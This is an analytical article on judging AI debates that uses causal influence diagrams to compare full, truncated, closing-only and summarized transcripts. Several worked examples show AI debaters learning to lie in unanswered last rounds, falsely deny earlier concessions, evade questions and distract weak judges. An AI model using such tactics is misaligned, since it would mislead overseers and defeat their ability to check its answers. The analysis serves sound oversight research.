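# What the Judge of an AI Debate Sees: Full, Shortened and Summarized Transcripts

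## How an AI debate is judged and drawn as a causal diagram

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot check alone. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward that trains them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method to address a limit of training from human feedback. People can reward only answers they recognize as good, and an answer may have a flaw too subtle for them to find. In a debate, the opponent looks for the flaw and the judge follows the argument about it, which is hopefully easier than finding the flaw alone.

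"Debate" also refers to methods in which several models discuss a question and then vote, without a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debates with a judge, and what follows covers only the latter.

The 2018 rules give the judge the whole exchange. A designer could instead show the judge only the first half, the closing statements, or a summary by another model. That choice affects how often the judge gets the answer right and, because the verdict is also the debaters' reward, what they learn to write.

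### The rules of the game

A debate begins with a question, which both debaters see. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and names a winner. Each debater tries to maximize its own probability of winning, which makes the game zero-sum because one side's gain is the other's loss. A human judge also needs instructions, and Irving and colleagues suggest a simple one: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." After training, the operator can skip the argument and take the answer.

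"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply reverses the verdict the judge would have given before it, so the winner depends on where the judge stops reading.

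The case for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a liar should expect to lose to an honest opponent. One can then hope that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues don't claim to have proved the central claim, and they say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. They worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believed its conclusion, because it could leave a judge unpersuaded by a good refutation.

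Recent evidence suggests that the effect of debate depends on the kind of judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite claims about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know. Human judges picked the true claim 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Results were mixed when weaker AI models judged. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

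Experimenters also vary the rules. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns and had both write at the same time, because a debater who has already read the other's statement for that round may have an edge with the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters different roles, with Alice solving a mathematics problem and Bob criticizing her solution. Their judge votes eight times on each debate, and if six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The rewards add up to one instead of zero, which does not change the equilibria.

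### Reading a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram shows who decides what, with what information and for what purpose. Each node stands for something that could turn out in more than one way. An arrow from one node to another means that changing the first could change the second. The arrows never form a loop.

The nodes come in three types. A chance node, usually drawn as a circle, takes its value according to fixed probabilities that depend on the nodes with arrows into it. A decision node, drawn as a square, has no probabilities until an agent picks a rule for it. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, holds a number that some agent wants to be as large as possible. Arrows into a decision node mark what the agent knows when it chooses, and the agent can base its decision only on the nodes those arrows come from. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*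 (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) calls these arrows information links and draws them as dotted lines, though "observation arrow" is a plainer name.

With several agents, each with its own squares and diamonds, the diagram becomes a causal game. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a job market in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. A chance node determines whether a worker is hard-working or lazy. The worker knows which, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system then decides whether to offer a job, and it has an observation arrow from the degree but none from the worker's temperament. The worker gains 5 from a job, and loses 1 by studying if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. The firm has a reason to consider the degree only because it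 can't see the worker's temperament.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines causal influence diagrams and proves its results for diagrams with a single decision, drawn as a square. A debate has a square for every statement, and the squares belong to two rival agents. An analyst can still use the single-decision results by studying one statement at a time and holding every other decision rule fixed, but finding out whether those other rules would stay fixed requires analyzing the debate as a game.

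### The debate diagram

The 2019 paper applies this notation to several proposals for safe AI, including debate. Its debate diagram starts with a node Q for the user's question. The statements come next, as decision nodes with one colour for each system. Everitt and colleagues write them as Aᵢᵏ, meaning the *i*-th statement by system *k*, where *k* is 1 or 2. The node J follows and represents the user's judgment. The last two nodes, R¹ and R², are utility nodes for the two systems' rewards, and both depend on J.

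The rules of a debate determine which arrows its diagram needs. In a small example, Alice and Bob speak twice each, in the order A1, B1, A2, B2, and the two rival answers count as part of the question, Q. Both debaters know the question, so Q has an arrow to each of the four statements. They also read what came before, so each statement has an arrow to every later one, which adds six. The judge, J, reads the question and all four statements, which adds five arrows, and two more lead from J to the rewards, for a total of seventeen. If the debaters write simultaneously in each round, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the arrows from A1 to B1 and from A2 to B2 disappear and fifteen remain.

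This diagram deliberately has no node for the correct answer. Everitt and colleagues introduce debate as a way to reward answers that nobody can check in reasonable time, such as advice on climate change that would take a hundred years to prove right or wrong. A statement, however good, can therefore affect a debater's reward only by changing the verdict, J, either directly or through the replies it provokes.

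Everitt and colleagues assign every decision and utility node to one of the two debating systems, so the judgment, J, is a chance node. This means that what the judge reads fixes the probability of each verdict. That is a substantive assumption about judges, and it is harder to accept when the judge reads less than the full transcript.

### Four ways to change what the judge reads

The transcript is everything the debaters said to each other, in order, and the view is whatever part or version of it the judge reads. In the 2018 rules the two are identical. Judges in existing experiments also see the whole transcript, but they lack other information. Kenton and colleagues hid each debater's private reasoning from the judge and the opponent. In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the debaters saw the whole image while the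 judge saw only the four or six pixels they chose to reveal.

With the full transcript as the view, the verdict in the small debate is some function of five inputs:

J = f(Q, A1, B1, A2, B2)

A designer might apply four operations to this, and they affect the diagram differently. The 2019 paper draws none of them, so what follows extends its diagram.

A length limit takes effect before anything enters the transcript. It shrinks the set of statements that a debater can choose from at each square and leaves all seventeen arrows in place. The judge still reads the whole, shorter transcript. Carro and colleagues asked for at most 100 words a turn to hold the attention of human judges. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, and backed up the instruction with a penalty proportional to the excess. Unlike a hard cap, a penalty still lets Bob write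 400 words, but it adds an arrow from his statement directly to his reward, without passing through the judge.

Truncation removes part of the transcript after the debaters have finished, and the judge reads the rest. If only the first exchange is left, the verdict becomes J = f(Q, A1, B1), and the diagram loses the arrows from A2 and B2 into J. A2 and B2 stay in the diagram because the debaters still choose them, and Bob still reads A2 before writing B2. If the designer cuts at a random point, the diagram also needs a chance node for the cut.

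Whether the debaters expect the transcript to be cut makes a large difference, and causal games can represent this. Hammond and colleagues separate changes that agents learn of before choosing their strategies ("pre-policy") from changes imposed on strategies already chosen ("post-policy"). A designer who truncates every transcript throughout training is making a pre-policy change, since training will adapt the debaters to it. A designer who trains on full transcripts and then trims one long debate to save an evaluator's time is making a post-policy change, and the debaters will have argued as if the judge would see the full transcript. Hammond and colleagues point out that the distinction depends on what the agents know, not on the order of play.

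Closing-only judging is an extreme form of truncation in which the judge sees only the question and each side's last statement, so J = f(Q, A2, B2). It needs its own name because each debater has seen more of the debate when writing the last statement than when writing any earlier one. Bob writes B2 after reading every other statement, and he can restate, answer or misreport any of them to a judge who can't check the earlier ones.

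A summary changes the shape of the diagram. A further model, the summarizer, reads the transcript and writes a text Z, and the judge reads only that:

Z = h(Q, A1, B1, A2, B2) and J = f(Q, Z)

All four direct arrows from statements to verdict disappear, but each statement can still affect the verdict through Z, to the extent that it affects the summary. If the summarizer is a model that is not updated during training, Z is a chance node. If training rewards the summarizer, Z becomes a decision node with its own utility, and the debate has a third player.

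### Two models of the judge

The effect of deleting an arrow into J depends on what kind of judge J is. A judge may have learned from full transcripts that an objection without a reply is usually sound. If the transcript is then cut just after Bob's objection, Alice's reply is missing, and a judge who still applies that rule will decide for Bob. A judge who knows about the cut and cares about being right will see that the missing reply is not evidence for Bob's objection, and will look for other grounds.

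One can model the judge as a fixed rule, a chance node whose function *f* stays the same however the view changes. This fits a frozen judge, a model that nobody updates while the debaters train against it. Kenton and colleagues never updated their judge, a Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. Irving and colleagues trained their MNIST judge beforehand to recognize digits from random pixels and did not update it during the debates. A fixed rule also fits their proposal to save human time by training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates.

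The alternative is to make the judge a player. J becomes a square, the arrows into it become observation arrows, and the diagram gains a node for the correct answer and a diamond that rewards the judge for matching it. The correct answer has an arrow to that diamond but none to J, because a judge who could see the answer would not need the debate. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for when such a drawing is justified. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A model fails this test while its weights are frozen, even if its verdicts look sensible. A person probably passes if they read half a transcript more warily after learning that the other half is missing. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the human in debate as a passive judge, which fits the rules as written better than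 it fits how people behave.

The job market example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working and that a lottery with even odds decides who goes to university, so a degree no longer indicates whether a worker is hard-working. Hammond and colleagues calculate that a firm which knows this will offer everyone a job, giving the worker an expected payoff of 4.25. If the firm kept hiring only graduates, the worker's expected payoff would be 1.75, and the firm's would fall from 0.5 to 0. The firm receives the same information in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how it responds.

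A chance node comes with a function of particular inputs, so a designer who deletes an arrow into it must also say how the function works without that input. A language model used as the judge returns a verdict on almost any text, so in practice it supplies a new function, though perhaps one that nobody has examined. A decision node has no function until the agent chooses one, so after an arrow into it is deleted, the remaining observations and the unchanged goal are enough to define the player's problem.

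A player can therefore always ignore a statement, so showing it more of the transcript cannot lower the best accuracy it can reach, as long as the debaters' strategies stay the same. Everitt and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, call an observation material when removing its arrow lowers the best result that the decider can reach. A fixed rule cannot adapt to ignore a statement, so an extra page may make its verdicts less accurate. Holding the debaters' strategies fixed is a strong assumption, because debaters in training respond to what the judge reads.

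Some judges fall between the two models. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) shows how to represent commitment, where an agent gains an advantage by binding itself to a policy before the game begins. For example, a judge might announce before the debate that any unanswered objection will count against the side that ignored it. The judge acts as a player when choosing that rule and as a fixed rule from then on. A frozen judge whose prompt mentions that earlier statements are missing is also a borderline case. The warning may well change its verdicts, but in the diagram the warning is one more input to the same function.

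If an AI judge is trained as a player, the diagram needs a node for the correct answer, which somebody has to supply. Irving and colleagues kept the MNIST judge fixed for this reason. Training the judge and debaters together, they wrote, would assume knowledge of the truth at game time, and the purpose of debate is to do without that knowledge.

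## What debaters are rewarded for when the judge misses a statement

Deleting an arrow from a statement to the verdict takes information away from the judge and removes one way the statement could earn its author a reward. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues give one graphical test for the value of information to the judge and another for the debater's instrumental control incentives.

### Two tests on the diagram

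Information has value if a decider could do better by having it before the decision. To test a node X, an analyst draws an observation arrow from X to the decision and checks whether the best attainable utility would fall without it. The answer depends on the probabilities, but the analyst can rule out some nodes from the graph alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that X can have value in a given diagram exactly when, with the arrow added, X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the decider observes. The test covers only nodes that the decision cannot affect.

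Two nodes are d-connected, roughly, if learning one could tell an observer something about the other. In a chain (X → W → Y) or a fork (X ← W → Y), an observer who already knows W learns nothing about Y from X. In a collider (X → W ← Y), X and Y are informative about each other only to an observer who knows W.

Replies in a debate are colliders. Suppose the judge is a player who wants to match the correct answer, T. Alice knows something about T, so T has arrows to her statements A1 and A2. Bob knows nothing about T and asks a question in B1. Alice's reply, A2, depends on both the question and the truth, so the diagram contains B1 → A2 ← T. Because the judge reads A2, B1 is d-connected to T, and seeing B1 may help the judge even though Bob has no knowledge to pass on. For example, if Alice replies "No, never", the judge learns little without knowing what Bob asked. If Alice had no statement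 after B1, the only link from B1 to T would run back through A1, which the judge has already read, so an ideal judge could skip Bob's question.

An instrumental control incentive is the incentive of an agent with decision D and utility U to influence a variable X as a means to utility. Let U(X_d) be the utility the agent would get if X took the value it has under some decision *d* while everything else stayed as it was. The agent has the incentive in a given situation if the expected value of U(X_d) differs from the expected value of U under every optimal policy. A diagram allows this incentive exactly when it has a directed path from D through X to one of the agent's utility nodes.

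Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain by changing the user's opinions. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that the user's later opinions cannot affect the reward. The definition also excludes side effects. If every optimal policy changes X but X leads to no utility node, the agent has no incentive to control X.

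A debater can have reason to make any statement that could affect the verdict, even one that isn't worth the judge's time to read because it has no connection to the correct answer.

Both tests show only whether an incentive is possible. No choice of probabilities can produce the incentive if the required path is missing. If the path is present, some choice of probabilities produces it, but the debate in question may have different probabilities and so may lack the incentive. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the graph doesn't help compare the strength of two incentives.

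### From one decision to several players

Everitt and colleagues prove both tests for a single decision, so a conclusion about A2 holds only while the rules for the other statements stay fixed. If Alice starts writing A2 differently, Bob may find a better way to reply, and the analyst has to apply the tests again.

Koller and Milch addressed this problem in 2003 with multi-agent influence diagrams, from which causal games descend. They defined strategic relevance, a relation between decision rules. Bob's rule for B2 is strategically relevant to Alice's rule for A2 if changing his rule could change which rule is best for her. One can check for this on the graph, again using d-connection. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) gives an example from deterrence, in which one agent decides whether to send an explicit warning and an adversary decides whether to launch an aggressive operation.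 Drawing the adversary's choice as a decision node lets the analyst ask how the adversary would respond to a change in the warning policy.

Hammond and colleagues extend strategic relevance to the probabilities at chance nodes. They give every node an extra parent that stands for the rule or distribution governing it, and draw arrows between these parents to show which rules depend on which. In a debate with a frozen judge, one of the extra parents is the judge's function *f*. The debaters' best rules depend on *f*, which stays the same whatever rules they use. If the judge is a player, its best rule also depends on theirs.

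Deleting an observation arrow can therefore change more than what one player sees. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* shows this by hiding the worker's degree from the firm in the job market game. The firm's best hiring rule then no longer depends on how workers decide whether to study. The paper calls a change "incentive invariant" if it preserves every such dependence, which hiding the degree does not.

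When half of all workers are hard-working and the firm sees the degree, Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium, which give the worker an expected payoff of 5, 4 or 3.5. The firm's expected payoff is 0.5 in all three. If the firm can't see the degree, studying only lowers the worker's payoff, so nobody studies. The firm hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 5. Hiding the degree removes the two equilibria in which workers study, and the firm's expected payoff stays at 0.5.

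Like a worker's degree, a debater's statement benefits the debater only through someone else's response. But statements usually take no effort to write, so while a worker stops studying if nobody can see the degree, a debater whose statement has no effect on the verdict just has no reason to prefer one text over another.

### Tracing the paths that remain

In the small debate, every statement has an arrow to each later statement and to the verdict. A1 can therefore reach the verdict along eight paths, directly or through some combination of B1, A2 and B2. If the designer deletes one statement's arrow to the verdict, that statement loses only its direct path. A1 would keep seven of its eight paths, B1 three of four, and A2 one of two, but B2 would lose its only path.

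If the judge doesn't see B2, Bob is indifferent to what he writes there, and the reward gives him no reason to make it true, relevant or responsive. This is the one case that the graph settles completely, because no probabilities could give him an incentive. Habits that training builds up in the visible statements will probably still appear in B2, because the same model usually writes all of a debater's statements.

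Truncating the debate after the first exchange removes every path from A2 and B2 to the verdict. It also changes Bob's incentives in B1, even though the arrow from B1 to the verdict is intact. When the judge reads the full debate, Bob has to consider that Alice could refute B1 in A2. After truncation, she can still write the refutation, but the judge won't read it. A false claim in B1 is therefore safer for Bob, and Alice has no reason to use A2 to expose it.

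If the judge misses A1, the result depends on how the debaters behave, because A1 can still affect the verdict through the seven remaining paths. Suppose that Bob writes the same replies whatever A1 says, and that Alice's own later statement ignores it too. A1 then has no effect on the verdict, so Alice is indifferent to what it says. This situation can sustain itself, because Alice has no reason to put anything of interest in A1 if nobody will respond to it, and neither debater has a reason to respond if it contains nothing of interest.

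*On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Pfeffer and Gal, 2007) studies when an agent has a reason to care about its decision. It considers only "well-distinguishing" strategies, in which an agent treats two situations differently only if the difference matters. When all agents play such strategies, four reasoning patterns cover every case in which an agent cares what it chooses. Each pattern corresponds to a set of paths in the game's diagram. An analyst can therefore check the diagram for the remaining routes by which a hidden statement might matter. If the statement lies on none of them, the debater who made it is indifferent to what it says.

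When a later visible statement responds to a hidden one, the hidden statement's author gains by shaping that response. In the holiday debate, suppose the judge starts reading at B1. Alice uses A1 to ask, without any evidence, how much a Bali hotel paid Bob for his recommendation. Bob answers in B1 that no hotel has ever paid him. To the judge, this denial looks unprompted, and the judge may wonder about it. Training might teach Bob to ignore such questions, but he would then also learn to ignore questions he ought to answer.

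Debaters can also use a visible statement to report a hidden one. Suppose the judge sees only A2 and B2, and Bob conceded in B1 that the passport would arrive too late. Alice writes in A2 that Bob conceded the point, and Bob denies it in B2. Since J = f(Q, A2, B2), the same closing statements give the same chance of each verdict whatever B1 said, so Bob's false denial works as well as it would if it were true. Under the full view, the judge could compare the denial with B1 and count the lie against Bob.

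The incentive to deceive thus moves from the hidden statement to the visible report of it. The graphical test can't detect this change, because under both views B2 has an arrow to the verdict and Bob can have an incentive to influence the verdict. The views differ in how much he gains from a false report. Audits and verified quotes might restore some of the penalty for misreporting.

### Admitting or evading

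An example shows how this can affect accuracy. Alice is honest and Bob is lying. In A1, Alice asks about the flaw in Bob's case. In B1, Bob either admits the flaw or evades the question. Both then write closing statements. The win rates below are assumed for illustration.

| What the judge sees | Bob wins after admitting | Bob wins after evading | Bob's best choice | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
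| Full transcript | 0% | 30% | Evade | 70% |
| Closing statements only | 50% | 50% | Indifferent | 50% |

When the judge reads the full transcript, Bob loses if he makes an admission. Evading looks bad but sometimes works, so he evades, and the judge is right 70% of the time. When the judge reads only the closing statements, each side claims to have won the exchange and the judge can't tell who did, so Bob wins half the time whatever he wrote in B1.

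Bob always picks the reply that is more likely to win, so the judge's accuracy equals one minus the larger of his two win rates. Under the full view, that is 1 − max(0, 0.3) = 0.7. If the judge got better at spotting evasions, so that Bob won only 10% of the time after evading, accuracy would rise to 0.9. Making admissions more damaging would not change accuracy, because Bob already avoids them.

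Alice's incentives change too. Suppose she would win half of her debates without asking a question. Under the full view, asking raises her chances from 50% to 70%, so training will reward her for finding good questions. Under closing-only judging, asking leaves her chances at 50%, so training won't reward her for what she writes in A1, and the middle of the debate may gradually lose its content.

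The example also shows how a test on finished debates can mislead. Suppose a designer trains the debaters with closing-only judging, and Bob, who is indifferent between admitting the flaw and evading, admits it half the time. The designer then shows the judge the full transcripts. Bob wins none of the debates in which he admitted the flaw and 30% of the others, or 15% overall, so the judge is right 85% of the time. If the designer then trains the debaters with full-transcript judging because of this result, Bob will learn to evade every time and accuracy will settle at 70%. In the terms used by Hammond and colleagues, 85% is the accuracy after a post-policy change, and 70% is the accuracy after a pre-policy change.

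The weakest assumption is that closing statements reveal nothing about the exchange. Alice may describe an evasion that happened more convincingly than Bob can describe an answer he never gave. If so, a judge who sees only the closing statements would be right more than 50% of the time when Bob evades. But Bob would still evade or admit depending on which gave him the better chance of winning, so evidence in the closing statements helps the judge only to the extent that it lowers Bob's win rate after his best reply.

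### Why more information can hurt a judge

In the evasion example, the judge does better with more text, but in other games more text can make a judge do worse. Extra information can't hurt an ideal decider acting alone, such as somebody guessing how a coin landed, because the guesser can ignore what doesn't help and how the coin lands doesn't depend on what the guesser sees. David Blackwell proved a general version of this result, which is the starting point of *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014).

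Other players do react, as in Bertschinger and colleagues' example of two manufacturers who choose how much of the same good to produce. For a numerical illustration, suppose that production is free and that the price is 12 minus the total output. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing its own, the leader produces 6 and the follower's best response is 3. The price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

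The follower has more information than before and earns 7 less. It could have avoided this by convincing the leader that it would ignore what it saw and produce 4 anyway. But once the leader has produced 6, producing 4 would earn the follower only 8 instead of 9. The leader knows this, so the threat isn't credible.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost every game, if there are no restrictions on how the information channels may change, some small change gives a player more information but a lower expected payoff. The theorem doesn't show which changes do this. In their numerical study of a leader and a follower, a slightly clearer view of the leader's move hurt the follower at some noise levels and helped at others. Deleting an arrow in a debate is a specific and rather large change, so its effect has to be worked out for the case at hand.

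*In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) studies games in which a sender writes a message and a receiver then acts, and finds that gathering facts beforehand can leave the receiver worse off. When the receiver has two possible actions, as a debate judge does, this can happen even in the games that the paper classes as simple, if there are at least four states of the world and three possible messages. Debates allow far more messages but have two opposed senders, so the result applies only as an analogy.

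Extra text might hurt an ideal judge in a debate like the following. An honest debater could settle the question by writing out a full proof in her closing statement, but the proof is long, and a penalty on long statements would take 0.3 off her score, when a win is worth 1. The other debater is lying and has no proof.

Suppose first that the judge sees only the closing statements and tosses a coin if neither contains a proof. The honest debater expects a reward of 0.5 without the proof and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 with it, so she writes the proof and the judge is right every time.

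Suppose the judge also reads the opening statements, and they lead the judge to the honest side 80% of the time. The debaters can't tell in advance which debates those will be. The honest debater's expected reward is 0.8 without the proof and still 0.7 with it, so the debater leaves the proof out and accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

The judge's preferred policy is to announce that it will toss a coin unless a debater supplies a proof. But once it has read the opening statements and found no proof, it will be right 80% of the time if it follows them and only 50% of the time if it tosses a coin. If it chooses the more accurate option, it will follow the statements despite its announcement. The honest debater can predict this, just as the leading manufacturer can predict what the follower will do.

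### Commitment and distraction

Hiding text can thus work as a commitment. The judge in the proof example gains from the honest debater knowing that it can't fall back on the opening statements, not from ignorance itself. For this to work, the debaters must know about the restriction before they write, and the judge must have no way around it.

A judge who could commit in advance to a decision rule would not need to hide any of the transcript from itself. It could choose a rule that ignores everything except the closing statements, so seeing more could never lower the best accuracy it could secure. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* includes a game in which commitment helps. The player who moves first earns 2 in the only equilibrium, but earns 3 by committing to an action that would otherwise be worse for it whatever the other player did, because the commitment changes the other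 player's response.

This argument for hiding text is therefore strongest for human judges, who may find it hard to ignore evidence they have read. A frozen judge already follows a fixed rule, so a designer who wants it to require proofs can look for a model or prompt that produces that behaviour and still show the judge the whole transcript.

Distraction is a separate reason to hide text from the judge. An imperfect judge may give weight to confidence, repetition or an irrelevant attack, and so do worse after reading more, even if the debaters never adapt. Claude Sonnet 4's apparent loss of accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues may be an example. Causal influence diagrams do not help much with this problem, because the arrow from a statement to the verdict looks the same whether the statement informs the judge or misleads it. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that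 an analysis of rational agents' incentives tends to miss problems of bounded rationality and of adversarial inputs to an imperfect system.

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by testing the shorter view before and after the debaters train under it. If the judge is more accurate when it sees only the closing statements of debates in which the debaters expected it to read everything, it was reading the rest badly. Commitment can't explain that improvement, because the debaters had no chance to respond to the change. If accuracy improves only after the debaters train under the shorter view, their behaviour must have changed.

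Once an irrelevant feature sways the judge, training will also reward debaters for distracting the judge with more of it, as with critics who grow verbose. Hiding the early statements stops debaters from using them to distract the judge directly, but the same techniques will still work in whatever the judge can see.

### Effort moves to what the judge reads

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, an economics paper by Holmström and Milgrom (1991), studies a similar problem in which an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on the skills that the test covers and less on curiosity and creative thinking. Stronger rewards for the measured task make this worse when the tasks compete for the same time and attention.

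A simple model applies the idea to debate. Suppose a debater has 10 units of effort to divide between answering questions in the middle of the debate, *a*, and writing the closing statement, *c*. The debater's chance of winning rises with the score

w√a + √c, where a + c = 10

The weight *w* is how much the middle of the debate counts. It is set to 1 when the judge sees the full transcript, and the debater then does best by putting 5 units of effort into the answers and 5 into the closing statement. If a random cut removes the middle half the time, *w* falls to 0.5 and the best split is 2 units for the answers and 8 for the closing statement. If the judge sees only the closing statement, *w* is 0 and all 10 units go into it. The square roots give effort diminishing returns, so effort on the middle falls gradually instead of dropping to zero as soon as the closing statement counts for more.

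The comparison depends on effort spent answering questions taking away from effort spent on the closing statement. A teacher has a limited number of hours. An AI debater may face a similar limit if the whole debate has a word budget, or if training can improve only so many skills at once. Without such a limit, the debater could answer questions carefully without weakening its closing statement, though it might have no reason to if the judge sees only the closing. The comparison also leaves out any help that good answers give to the closing statement. If an honest debater needs a clear exchange in the middle to write a strong closing, it will still put some effort into that exchange even when *w* is 0.

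Another difference is that a school values creative thinking for its own sake, while the designer of a debate values the middle of the transcript mainly for its effect on the verdict. If debaters put less effort into the middle, that matters only if it makes the verdict less accurate. It does in the evasion example, because Alice's question and Bob's response are the judge's best evidence about who is lying.

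Holmström and Milgrom found that a fixed wage can be better than performance pay when an important task is impossible to measure and the employee would do some of it anyway. A language model also starts debate training with useful habits, such as answering questions. Rewards that depend less on the verdict would probably weaken those habits more slowly, but they would also give debaters less reason to find flaws in each other's arguments.

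## The case for showing the judge the whole transcript

The simplest choice is to show the judge the whole transcript. Each statement can then affect the verdict directly, so a debater can lose because of something it wrote in any round. This threat is the main reason to show the full transcript, and the extra information the judge receives is a lesser one.

### Holding debaters to what they wrote

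A judge with the whole transcript can catch a debater who contradicts itself. Bob, for example, concedes a point about the passport in B1 and denies it in B2. Alice reminds the judge of the concession in one sentence in A2 instead of arguing the point again, and the judge can quickly check B1.

The judge needn't catch every contradiction. Suppose Bob wins 30% of debates when he stands by his concession. When he denies it, he wins half of the debates in which the judge misses the contradiction and none of the others. If *r* is the chance that the judge notices, denial pays only when

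0.5(1 − r) > 0.3

which means that *r* is below 40%. Under closing-only judging, *r* is zero.

The full transcript also exposes selective quotation. Suppose Bob quotes a sailor as saying "I never trusted the captain", and Alice replies with the rest of the sentence, "until he pulled me out of the water." A judge who reads both knows what the sailor meant and that Bob cut the sentence short. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) built this comparison into the judge's screen. Their judges had to answer questions about stories they couldn't read, and a panel beside the transcript listed all of both debaters' quotations in the order they appeared in the story.

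A judge needs to see the earlier rounds to apply some ordinary rules of debate. Under the rules in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an unanswered argument counts as conceded, a reply made only in the final speech counts for less, and a debater who changes position loses credibility. But seeing those rounds doesn't guarantee that a model will apply such rules well. The study's AI jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions and gave the opposition 71.7% of the wins, although the topics were balanced.

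A permanent record can hurt honest debaters too. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to rule against anyone caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters also misread things, and instead asked judges only which answer was correct. The judges still tended to rule strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. In 8% of the debates that ended with a wrong verdict, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it.

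### A debate that can always go another round

If the debaters know which statement is the last, whoever makes it can include a false claim that nobody will answer. Michael and colleagues avoided this by letting the judge decide when to stop. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and then either ended the debate or asked for another round. Because a debater could never be sure that a lie would go unanswered, Michael and colleagues recommend debates of unlimited length.

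The threat has to be credible. Suppose a false claim wins Bob 60% of the debates that end before Alice can reply and 10% of the debates in which she replies, while without the claim he would win 30%. If *q* is the chance of another round, lying pays when

0.6(1 − q) + 0.1q > 0.3

or when *q* is below 60%. In a known last round, *q* is zero and Bob lies. The argument also needs a judge who reads both the claim and the reply, wherever in the debate they fall.

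Judges in the experiment could take as long as they liked over the arguments, but each extra round lowered their score, which gave them a reason to stop. The score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued. A judge who is 90% sure, and whose confidence is accurate, expects to lose 0.47 to the remaining doubt, so paying 0.05 for another round may be worthwhile. At 99.5%, the remaining doubt costs only 0.045 and no further round can pay for itself. An ideal judge would therefore ask for more unless it was almost certain or expected to learn very little. The debaters paid no such penalty, since a debater who expected to lose would then have wanted to lose quickly.

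Real judges stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had ended the debate after one round, and in another 8% they had stopped right after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. The extra round would especially help against a persuasive lie, because such a lie makes the judge want to stop.

The evidence that unlimited length helps is indirect. Earlier experiments on the same set of reading questions, with debates of one or two turns, found no significant gain in accuracy. Michael and colleagues found one and attribute it partly to the open-ended format, but their judges could also question the debaters and had no access to the story, whereas the earlier judges could skim it. Their debates averaged 2.7 rounds, so if the threat of further rounds did work, it did not require long debates.

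### Anthropic's 2023 agenda

Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham wrote a debate agenda for Anthropic and New York University that explicitly has the judge see the whole debate. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes the main features from their working draft. Two debaters argue over a question with two possible answers, in a single dialogue with the judge. Under the heading "Entire argument is evaluated", the draft rules out both splitting the debate into a tree of sub-questions and telling the judge to concentrate on one crux. Bowman and Lanham expected this to make debate less brittle, but they also expected that some questions would take an enormous amount of work to settle and that others might be impossible.

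Bowman (2023) gives the reason for accepting that drawback in a talk from the same year, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, which describes two partly redundant safeguards. The opponent looks for flaws, and the judge refuses to decide with confidence until one side has given a fully satisfactory case, even if that side has clearly argued better. An audience member asked what would happen if both debaters were wrong in the same way, so that neither noticed the flaw in the winning argument. Bowman answered that the human then has to check everything, and that a successful case would often be close to a proof.

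A judge who sees only part of the transcript can't tell whether a missing step is a gap in the argument or was in the part left out. Under the agenda's rules, such a judge would have to leave many debates undecided.

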